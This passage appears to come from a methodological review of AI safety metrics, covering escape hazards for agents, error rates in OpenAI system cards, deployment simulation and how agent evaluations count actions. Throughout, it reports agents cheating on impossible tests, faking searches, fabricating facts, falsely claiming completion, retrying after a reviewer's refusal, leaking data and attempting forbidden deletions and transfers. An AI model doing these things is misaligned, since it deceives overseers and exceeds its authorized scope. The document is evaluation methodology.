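Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tried to locate failures within runs. They tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated work scenarios, with another model pressing the agent to act unsafely for up to four turns. A judge model rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. Among 170 unsafe runs analyzed more closely, 93 (55%) had their earliest unsafe behavior within the agent's first two turns. A constant hazard would produce a similar share. If it made 47.1% of runs fail within four turns,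 58% of those failures would happen in the first two, so the 55% is not evidence that the hazard is highest at the start.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the hazard changes. Jia and colleagues ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, whereas a constant hazard would have raised it to 76%. Agents that resist pressure for four turns may have settled on a safe course, or most of the vulnerable cases may have failed by then. Runs could also end before reaching the limit, which would reduce exposure in the later turns. One would need to know how many runs were still going at each turn to separate these explanations.

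The extra turns raised the unsafe share most in scenarios designed to test instability over long tasks, from 62.9% to 80.0%. In scenarios about drifting away from the original goal, the share stayed at 62.9%. The overall increase was only 11 runs out of 180, and safety judgments are noisy. Pairs of people who labeled a sample of runs from the main experiment disagreed on 20% of them.

The hazard can also depend on what the agent has already done. Sending an email is harmless if the agent has read only public files, but it may leak data if the agent has read customer records. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, modeled this by tracking the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. They used fixed rules to convert this information into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.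 From 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, they estimated the chance of moving from each level to every other level in one step. Multiplying the matrix of these probabilities by itself gives the chance of a violation within any number of steps.

In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from every level. Pooling all the tasks gave the absurd result that a violation was more likely from the mild level (46%) than from the critical level (30%). This happened because the mild level occurred disproportionately in research and communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation.

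These figures come from one model in a simulated environment, and the labels are coarse. They are based on which tool the agent used, not on whether it removed the private details before sending an email, so some of the recorded violations may be harmless. Still, the study shows a limit of any rate per action, because two actions that are each acceptable, such as reading a record and sending a message, can together be a leak. A reviewer who assessed every action separately could record a failure rate of zero for a trajectory that failed.

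### Errors that the agent corrects

Dhodapkar and Pishori treat a violation as permanent, which makes sense for a leak because nobody can unsend an email. But many errors can be corrected. An agent may write a faulty line of code, see a test fail and fix the line, so the task still succeeds.

Let p be the chance of an error at each action, and c the chance that the agent repairs an error before the end of the task. If errors are independent and every unrepaired error ruins the task, the chance that a task of n actions fails is

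1 − [1 − p(1 − c)]^n.

An agent that makes an error on 2% of its actions and repairs 95% of those errors fails on 9.5% of 100-action tasks. The simple conversion, which ignores repairs, would predict 87%. An agent that makes a quarter as many errors (0.5% of actions) but repairs half of them fails more often, on 22% of tasks. Ignoring repairs also distorts error rates inferred from failed tasks. Applied to the first agent's 9.5% failure rate, the simple formula gives one error per 1,000 actions, when the agent makes one in 50.

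Repairs also undermine the assumption of a constant hazard. The agent has little time to notice an error made just before the end of a run, so the hazard of an unrepaired error may rise towards the end, even if the agent is equally careful throughout. Repairing an error takes additional actions, any of which could introduce another error. The agent may also build on an error before finding it, which produces clusters of further errors.

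Whether a repaired error should count depends on the definition of failure. For a task score, only the final state may matter. But an agent that deletes a customer's database and restores it an hour later has still caused an outage, which a safety record should include and a count of failed tasks would omit.

### Runs that stop

Dhodapkar and Pishori's model has no state for finishing a task, so it predicts that every agent left running will eventually commit a violation. In their technical tasks, however, only 3% to 4% of runs contained a violation, and the rest ended before one occurred. A model of risk over a run needs to include the ways a run can end.

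Bouke's *competing-hazards model* does this. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task within its authorized scope, stop safely by declaring the task infeasible or referring it to a human, or cause an effect outside that scope, which Bouke calls an *escape*. If none of these happens, it continues. A blocked attempt to leave the scope doesn't end the run. Let sₜ, gₜ and eₜ be the hazards of completion, safe stopping and escape at attempt t, and let hₜ be their sum. If a monitor can terminate the run, its hazard belongs in the sum too. The cumulative incidence of escape within K attempts is

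F(K) = Σ eₜ × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to K.

Each term is the chance that the run gets through the first t − 1 attempts without ending and the agent then escapes at attempt t. With constant hazards, the sum reduces to the formula in the previous section:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The simple conversion, 1 − (1 − e)^K, can exceed the ceiling of e/h because it counts runs that have already ended as still exposed.

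In Bouke's example from the previous section, completion and escape had equal hazards, and the incidence was 0.092 when each hazard was 1% and 0.446 when each was 10%. The speed at which runs end explains these results. After ten attempts, 82% of runs are still going in the first case and 11% in the second.

An operator who will tolerate an incidence of at most ε can solve the constant-hazard formula for the largest admissible budget:

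K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

This applies when ε is less than e/h. Otherwise, the risk of escape stays within the tolerance however large the budget is. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of escape and a 4% chance of completion. A tolerance of 10% then allows 13 attempts, compared with ten under the simple conversion, and a tolerance of 20% allows any number.

Bouke stresses that this limit depends on the hazards staying the same when the budget changes. An agent that knows it has two attempts left may behave differently from one that knows it has 50. In that case, using hazards measured under one budget to predict failures under another requires a model of how the agent responds to the budget.

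The risk also depends on whether one agent makes all the attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of escape. One agent allowed up to 100 attempts has a 43% chance of escaping. If ten independent agents are allowed up to ten attempts each, the chance that at least one escapes is 62%. The risk is higher with ten agents because a single agent stops once it completes the task, while the other nine continue after one of the ten completes it, unless somebody stops them.

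### Impossible tasks and the option to stop

If a task can't be completed within the permitted scope, the completion hazard is zero, and only a safe stop or outside intervention can end the run without an escape. In the following cases, the escape hazard is always 1% per attempt.

| Case | Completion hazard | Safe-stop hazard | Escape within 100 attempts | Escape with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
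| Possible task | 4% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Impossible task, agent never stops | 0 | 0 | 63% | 100% |
| Impossible task, agent sometimes stops | 0 | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Impossible task, agent stops readily | 0 | 19% | 5% | 5% |

The agent has the same probability of leaving its scope at every attempt in all four cases, so differences in stopping alone can change the risk per run by a factor of 12.

Data from real systems are consistent with this. Bouke calculates from developers' published figures that unauthorized coordination between agents was about 47 times as frequent on tasks the agents never solved as on tasks they solved. That ratio doesn't show how much the hazard differs, though. Unsolved tasks probably also involve more attempts, and frustration with a hard task, or whatever corresponds to it in an agent, could raise the hazard at each attempt.

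ImpossibleBench is a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. According to Bouke, giving the agent the option to stop and flag the task for a human reduced the cheating rate from 54% to 9%. This suggests that much of the cheating happened because the agent had no acceptable alternative.

The result doesn't show how the option worked, because the benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome. Suppose each run allows ten attempts. A cheating rate of 54% then corresponds to a hazard of 7.5% per attempt. If the option left that hazard unchanged, the agent would have to flag the task at about 75% of attempts to bring the cheating rate down to 9%. But the rate would also fall to 9% if the agent never used the option and its presence lowered the hazard to 0.9%. An operator would need to staff these two cases very differently,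 because nearly every run ends with a request for help in the first, while most runs end in honest failure in the second.

The two percentages also don't measure how often an agent stops unnecessarily. An agent that flags every difficult task would do well on ImpossibleBench, where no task has a legitimate solution, but would be nearly useless elsewhere. To measure this, evaluators would have to offer the same option on solvable tasks and count how often the agent gives up on them.

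### What the agent tries and what the environment allows

Even a correctly estimated escape hazard belongs to an agent in a particular environment. Bouke writes it as the product of two probabilities:

eₜ = aₜ × bₜ,

where aₜ is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its scope, and bₜ is the chance that such an attempt takes effect. An agent that tries on 10% of attempts in an environment that blocks 90% of them has the same escape hazard as an agent that tries on 1% in an environment that blocks nothing. Moving both to an unprotected environment would reveal a tenfold difference.

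The Missing Boundary study, which Bouke cites, varied the pressure to reach a goal, the clarity of the constraints and the opportunity to do harm across 1,800 trajectories. Loss of control appeared only when the constraints were weakened and the agent had an opportunity to act, and it disappeared when the constraints were restored. This fits the idea that an escape requires both an inclination and an opening. But an agent may respond to a blocked attempt by giving up or by trying another route, so tighter permissions can change aₜ as well as bₜ.

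To estimate the hazards, evaluators need to log the outcome of each attempt, including blocked attempts, and the budget of each run. Suppose they start 100 runs. At the first attempt, two agents escape and 18 complete the task or stop safely, leaving 80 runs. Half of those had a budget of only one attempt, so 40 continue, and two of them escape at the second attempt. Counting four escapes in 100 runs gives 4%, but this treats the 40 runs that were cut off as safe. The escape hazard at the second attempt is 2/40, or 5%, and 80% of runs would have reached that attempt if their budgets had allowed it. The estimated incidence within two attempts is 2% + 80% × 5% = 6%.

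The 40 cut-off runs are *censored*, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was known. The calculation is valid if the evaluators set the budgets in advance. If they instead cut off runs that looked troublesome, the 40 remaining runs would be safer than the cut-off runs they stand in for, and 6% would be too low.

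## Why do error rates per claim, per answer and per question disagree?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer. A single wrong claim makes an answer count as wrong, so an answer with more claims has more chances to fail.

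Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer and 10% of them were wrong. If errors were independent, 65% of its answers would contain at least one. Cutting the error rate per claim by 23%, to 7.7%, would lower that share to 55% if the number of claims stayed at ten. The share would fall by only 15% because many wrong answers contain several errors and are still wrong after one is removed. For the share to fall by only 3%, GPT-5.5 would have to make about 12.5 claims per answer.

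In this example, "23% more likely to be correct" is taken to mean 23% fewer wrong claims. Literally, it means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if GPT-5.4 got no more than 81% of its claims right. That can't be ruled out, because the test was hard. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It warns that these conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, so neither percentage shows how often GPT-5.5 is wrong in everyday use.

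### The GPT-5 figures

An earlier release, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), allows a fuller calculation. OpenAI tested four models with web browsing switched on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model, also with web access, looked for major and minor factual errors. The first three columns of figures below come from a chart OpenAI published, and the last two are calculated from them.

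| Model | Claims wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | All claims per answer | Answers with any error, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 66% |

An average gpt-5-thinking answer has about 7.5 claims, of which 7.2 (95.5%) are correct. If errors were independent across claims, 29% of answers would contain at least one error, six times the published 4.8%. For o3, the same calculation gives 70%, about three times the published 22.0%.

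Part of the gap arises because the rate per claim includes minor errors, while the rate per answer counts only answers with at least one major error. Clustering and variation in answer length probably explain some of the rest, as they do with trajectories.

The published figures don't allow an exact split between these causes, but they show that clustering can't explain everything. An average gpt-5-thinking answer contains 0.34 wrong claims. If all of those errors were major, they would have to fall within the 4.8% of answers that contain a major error, at about seven per answer. The average answer has only 7.5 claims, so nearly every claim in those answers would have to be false. It is much more likely that most of the errors were minor. If errors didn't cluster at all, about one in seven of gpt-5-thinking's errors would be major, compared with about one in five for o3.

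So the share of gpt-5-thinking's answers with an error of any size is between 4.8% and 34%. It would be 34% if no answer contained more than one error. Someone who needs every detail to be right, such as an editor checking a reference book, can't tell from the card which end of that range is closer to the true share.

Which of the older models is better also depends on the unit. o3 has a slightly lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of answers with a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). It makes about one more claim per answer, so each answer has more chances to contain an error. Both differences in error rate are small and could be noise.

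The grader also adds uncertainty. When people independently assessed claims it had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors people had missed. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the 4.5% error rate being measured. Grading mistakes also affect the rate per answer more than the rate per claim. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, the rate per claim rises by about one percentage point, but 7% of flawless answers with 7.5 claims will appear to contain an error.

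### What counts as one claim

A claim, unlike an answer, has no obvious beginning or end. "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911" could count as one claim or two. If the second date were wrong, the sentence's error rate per claim would be 100% with one claim and 50% with two. The error rate per answer would be the same either way.

For two public tests of longer answers, LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI had o3 list every factual claim relevant to the prompt. Another instance of o3 then checked the claims on the web, in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The results are error rates per claim, so they depend on how finely o3 divided the text. That matters less when the same grader divides every model's answers, although a model that writes dense sentences may still get fewer claims than one that writes short ones.

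A model can also improve its rate per claim without removing any errors. An answer with one error in five claims has an error rate of 20%, and adding five obvious truths lowers it to 10%. A model can lower its rate per answer by writing less and leaving out useful information. Publishing the number of claims per answer beside both rates, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, makes either change visible.

OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers against lists of desirable features, and longer answers have more opportunities to include them. OpenAI corrects for this by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, had the highest raw score of five models in the GPT-5.5 card, at 64.2, but the lowest after the correction, at 50.9. Length has the opposite effect on error rates per answer, making long answers look worse.

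### Later system cards

OpenAI has used different units since then. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports the share of answers with any error in conversations that users had flagged, but no rate per claim. It also reports how often the model repeats the specific error that a user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly better than GPT-5.5 on that measure, but its overall share of answers with errors was only slightly lower.

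Length affects the second measure less. The unit is still an answer, but only one particular mistake counts, so adding ten claims doesn't create ten more chances to fail. The drawback is that the measure misses any new mistake a model makes in place of the old one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions released in August, returns to reporting errors both per claim and per answer. It covers three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations with flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI says Sol's error rates are roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, cites a reduction of about 68% in answers with at least one error. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and the unit used.

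In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) returned to the two measures from July and again gave no rate per claim. Readers therefore can't tell whether Astra improved on Sol because its claims were more accurate or because it made fewer of them. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

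Comparing rates across cards is even riskier. According to the AI news site Aigazine, the card for GPT-5.2 reported that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its answers had a major error. The original card reported 4.5% and 4.8% for what appears to be the same model. The rate per claim fell by about three quarters while the rate per answer rose by about half, which suggests that the prompts, the grader or the rules for counting had changed. The later figures also imply an average of at least 6.6 claims per answer, because the share of answers with an error can't exceed the average number of errors per answer.

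### Wrong answers per question

Evaluators don't need to count claims when questions are short and factual, because each answer is either right or wrong. But a model can decline to answer, and evaluators then have to decide whether to include those questions in the denominator.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has a "hallucination rate" that leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right. The rate therefore measures what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer: whether it gives a wrong one or holds back. To convert it into wrong answers per question asked, multiply by the share of questions not answered correctly:

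wrong answers per question = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

The conversion can reverse the ranking of two models. A model with a hallucination rate of 80% and an accuracy of 70% gives a wrong answer to 24% of questions, while one with a hallucination rate of 40% and an accuracy of 20% gives a wrong answer to 32%. When the first model doesn't produce the correct answer, it is twice as likely to give a wrong one instead of abstaining, but this situation arises on only 30% of questions, compared with 80% for the second model.

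Learning more facts can raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, although it still gives 20 wrong answers.

SimpleQA, an older test with short answers, shows the same effect in real models. The GPT-5 card gives each model's accuracy and hallucination rate without web access, which are 22% and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. These add up to much less than 100%, so both must be shares of all questions asked, and the model must have declined the other 52%. The last two columns of this table convert the card's rates to other denominators.

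| Model | Correct | Wrong, per question asked | Wrong, per question attempted | Wrong, per question not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 74% | 35% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 54% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

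Several rankings change. o3 gives fewer wrong answers per question than GPT-4o, but it looks worse by the AA-Omniscience definition because it almost never declines to answer. Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain that reversal, but it could explain the one between gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, whose rates in the last column are close.

gpt-5-thinking-mini has the fewest wrong answers per question asked, but when it does answer, it is wrong more often than not. For a person deciding whether to believe an answer on the screen, the rate per question attempted is the relevant one, and gpt-5-thinking does best on it. The rate per question asked is more useful to a company that feeds thousands of questions into a model and wants to know how many false answers will end up in its records. The rate in the last column helps a developer who wants to train a model to admit ignorance.

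### Misbehavior per 100,000 turns

All of these tests use prompts that somebody selected, often because they are difficult. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, published in June 2026, tries to estimate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and pick a user message at random.
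2. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Have a grading model label that answer for each kind of misbehavior, and have an automated audit look for new kinds.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues use one assistant turn, or answer, as the unit, and express rates per 100,000 turns because the rates are low. Their 20 categories include forbidden content, such as harassment, and deceptive behavior, such as lying about a tool's results.

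One of the categories, "fabricated facts", occurred in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns, or 0.3%. This is consistent with error rates of several percent per answer because it counts a much narrower set of errors. It excludes honest mistakes and covers only cases where the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be either 15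 or 6.7 per 100,000.

In the most quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), all involving forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, was right in seven of the 13. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

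Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's GPT-5.4 estimates with a simpler forecast that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. The two did about equally well overall. The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where rates changed, and did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Since nobody knows in advance which categories those will be, this is a more modest achievement than the 92% figure suggests.

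The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation had predicted a steep fall, but the behavior became about three times as common.

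To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because OpenAI can improve its simulator more easily than it can foresee what users will ask. But a simulator that imitates tools poorly is likely to miss tool-related failures like calculator hacking.

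OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a behavior occurs exactly once per 200,000 messages on average, a sample of 200,000 turns would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time.

Declaring the unit also doesn't make forecasts comparable from one card to the next. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimated that 56 per 100,000 turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. In the GPT-5.6 card, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the same simulation, even though the second estimate is about a sixth of the first. It had altered the simulation so much between the two cards that it considered a fair check of the older forecasts infeasible.

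### What a rate per turn leaves out

A rate per turn doesn't give the share of conversations that go wrong. If 35.2 of every 100,000 turns involve calculator hacking, the chance of at least one case in a ten-turn conversation could be from 0.035% to 0.35%, depending on how the cases cluster. The number of people affected depends on how turns are distributed among users.

The error rate also depends on how researchers sample conversations. Williams and colleagues describe choosing uniformly among user messages, which gives long conversations more weight. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes choosing uniformly among conversations and replaying the final answer, which gives each conversation the same weight. Suppose half of all conversations have one turn and half have 19, and the model misbehaves on 10 of every 100,000 turns in the short ones and 50 of every 100,000 in the long ones. The first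 method gives 48 per 100,000 and the second gives 30.

The simulation is also limited in long conversations, because all the earlier answers come from the older model. It would not reproduce a case where the new model misread a request in its first answer and built on that misreading for the next ten. It also would not show how users adapt to the new model. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments. That is some reassurance about average rates, but less about failures that develop slowly, such as encouraging a lonely user to become dependent.

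OpenAI tests for those failures separately, with simulated users who talk to the model at length about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The unit of the score is unclear. In the August card, OpenAI says it judges whether *any* answer in a conversation violates its policy, but it defines the score as the share of assistant *messages* that don't. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm. If that is a share of conversations, about 10% of them contained a violation. If it is a share of messages, and each conversation has ten messages that fail independently, about 65% did. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

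For agents, one turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and a turn with one unauthorized deletion counts the same as a turn with 20. The main study excluded Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), business accounts, API use and conversations with file attachments, so its rates describe people chatting with ChatGPT. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues simulated coding work by OpenAI's staff, using another model to imitate the tools' responses.

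Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use.

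The public data separated common failures from rare ones fairly well. For the three models in the main study, forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Individual forecasts could be much further off. Across all five models, 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

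It did far worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Its errors on these were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Around two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A model does little work in each turn of these conversations, so it has little opportunity to misreport any. Both datasets give a rate per 100,000 turns, but their turns contain different amounts of exposure.

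## What do agent evaluations count as an action, an attempt or a trajectory?

Agent evaluations share no unit comparable to the answer in chatbot evaluations. Bouke examined 102 agent evaluations to see whether an outsider could use their published results to estimate the hazards in the competing-hazards model. None of the published results included everything required for the estimate.

### An audit of 102 evaluations

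Bouke searched research listings, conference proceedings and publications by developers and safety institutes for evaluations dated between January 2025 and late September 2026. Bouke included an evaluation if the agent took more than one step and the researchers measured at least one relevant behavior, such as unauthorized action, cheating, stopping on an infeasible task or running out of budget. Bouke then asked the same questions about each one.

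| Question | Answers for the 102 evaluations |
|---|---|
| What is one attempt? | 17 different units |
| Can the budget serve as a measure of exposure? | 30 yes, 19 only as a fixed condition, 53 no |
| Do the results separate running out of budget from failing? | 10 yes, 10 partly, 79 no, 3 unclear or not applicable |
| Do the results separate blocked attempts from completed ones? | 11 yes, 12 partly, 79 no |
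| Do the researchers say whether the agent knew its budget? | 90 don't say |
| Did the researchers release step-by-step records? | 20 in full, 6 in part, 33 no, 43 unclear |

The 17 units range from a tool call to a minute of clock time. The 53 evaluations with an unusable budget either count only whole runs, episodes or tasks, or don't state the budget in the same unit as the attempts. Readers can learn what share of runs failed, but not how many chances each run had to fail.

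When evaluators count runs that exhaust their budget as ordinary failures, readers can't see how much the failure rate depends on the chosen limit. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) reported the two separately. They ran 12 models on command-line tasks, first with free access to the computer and then under strict security restrictions. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the restrictions, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that failed at the time limit rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended earlier with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. So nearly half of the failed runs under the restrictions had run out of time. With more time, some of them might have succeeded or done damage.

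Bouke's counts are less exact than they look. One auditor extracted the answers. A second person re-answered the main questions for 30 of the evaluations from the same sources, without seeing the first auditor's answers, and agreed on the attempt unit in only half of them. Many disagreements arose where a paper used "turn", "tool call" and "run" interchangeably, which somewhat supports Bouke's complaint. A third pass over 50 evaluations changed about a fifth of the first auditor's answers (108 of 550). The other 52 evaluations still rest on a single reading, and Bouke had only the abstracts of six.

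Bouke recorded a "no" if a paper didn't mention separating blocked attempts or exhausted budgets, so some researchers may have kept unpublished records. Resolving the doubtful answers the other way would raise the number of papers that merge exhausted budgets with failures from 79 to 90, but wouldn't change the overall finding. Xu and Wu's study of reasoning effort, with 840 published runs, came closest to meeting all the requirements. It fixed its budgets at 20 and 32 turns and recorded both attempted and completed violations, but had no category for an agent that stops safely.

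### How counting rules move a rate

Two evaluations that both report failures per action may still count actions differently. Here is an invented run in which an agent tidies up a software project:

- The agent makes 20 tool calls in 17 turns, because it issues four of the calls in parallel.
- One call runs a script with ten file operations, one of which deletes a file that the agent had no permission to delete.
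- One call requests a download from a forbidden site. The network blocks it, and the download program automatically retries four times without success.
- One call starts a *sub-agent*, a second agent that takes over part of the task and makes 30 harmless calls of its own.

| What counts as one action | Actions | Failure rate, deletion only | Failure rate, deletion and blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
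| A turn of the main agent | 17 | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| A tool call by the main agent | 20 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| A tool call by either agent | 50 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Every logged operation | 63 | 1.6% | 9.5% |

The highest rate is more than seven times the lowest. Counting the sub-agent's calls cuts the rate per call by more than half, so a developer could lower that rate by delegating more routine work, without preventing any deletions. Splitting calls into operations lowers the rate if the added operations are harmless, but raises it if they repeat the failure. If all ten operations in the script had been forbidden deletions, the failure rate from deletions would be 2% per call (one in 50) but 16% per operation (ten in 63).

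Retries have a large effect on counts in real data. Under the strict restrictions, Davidovich and colleagues counted 5,800 blocked actions in the 2,051 runs that had complete logs, an average of 2.8 per run, although two thirds of the runs had none. Blocked network requests outnumbered denials of system privileges by 13 to one, but they occurred in fewer than twice as many runs (500 compared with 283). Runs with at least one blocked network request had 10.5 on average, and one run had 171.

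About 62% of the blocked network requests went to a destination that the system had already blocked in the same run. Counting each destination once per run would reduce the total from 5,250 to about 2,000. Davidovich and colleagues couldn't distinguish an agent's deliberate retries from a software installer's default ones, so the total of 5,250 is a poor measure of an agent's persistence.

Whether a retry counts as a failure also depends on the test. In one of OpenAI's tests, each run begins just after an automatic reviewer has refused the agent's command and told it not to try anything similar. A single similar command fails the run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of these runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying, and GPT-6 Astra failed none. In Davidovich and colleagues' data, the same behavior would only add to the number of blocked actions, and the run could still count as a success.

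*RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses a third rule. It searches the logs for four kinds of prohibited operation, such as access to protected files, and counts every match as an attempt, including repeated, failed and blocked ones. It reports the average number of attempts per trajectory, which doesn't show what share of trajectories had any. A total over all four types would also hide differences between them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had the second-highest number of network attempts but the lowest number of attempts on protected files.

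### Attempted and completed actions

An agent can request an action that the system doesn't carry out. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a run in which an agent tried to close a support ticket in the name of someone who wasn't authorized to close it. The simulated system refused, and a comparison of its state before and after showed no change. The agent then named the right person and closed the ticket. An evaluator would record one violation in this run when counting attempts, but none when counting effects.

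In *Fig* (2026), a system for eliciting misbehavior in groups of agents, graders assessing sabotage record separately whether an agent made a concrete attempt, whether the action took place, and whether it reduced another agent's ability to reach its goal. A rejected attempt counts only as an attempt. If the evidence doesn't settle a question, the grader leaves it open instead of entering "no". Neither the agent's own account nor a change in the score is sufficient evidence.

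Agents can attempt far more violations than they complete, but published figures need careful reading. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one condition the bank blocked prohibited transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them through. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%.

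The 82% comes from the condition with blocking and the 41% from the condition without it, so blocking can't explain the gap. The figures therefore don't show that the bank's controls stopped half of the violations, though Bouke treats them as measurements of the same runs. Yu and colleagues also removed random sampling from the model's output and gave the model the same observations in both conditions, so one would expect it to behave similarly in each.

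The denominator may explain the difference between the two rates. The paper gives 50 runs per type of task and condition in one place, but mentions 100 runs when it reports the rates. If 41 of 50 runs contained a violation in each condition, the model attempted violations in 82 of 100 runs and completed them in 41 of 100. The completion rate without blocking would then be 41 out of 50, or 82%, twice the published figure. This is conjecture, and in one of the paper's examples the model acted differently in the two conditions, which counts against it. Until someone clarifies the denominators, the 41% is weak evidence about how often attempts succeed.

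Bouke cites a cleaner, though small, comparison by Ivanov. In 25 runs, one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 (92%) and succeeded in three (12% of all runs, or 13% of those with an attempt). The 12% rate describes the harm under the existing protections, but the 92% rate is the relevant one for anyone who plans to relax them.

An agent's attempt rate also depends on how much the restrictions obstruct its task. In Davidovich and colleagues' study, agents hit a restriction in 14% of runs when the task's standard solution complied with the restrictions, 52% when that solution no longer worked but another did, and 68% when the restrictions made the task impossible.

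### Why a run usually counts once

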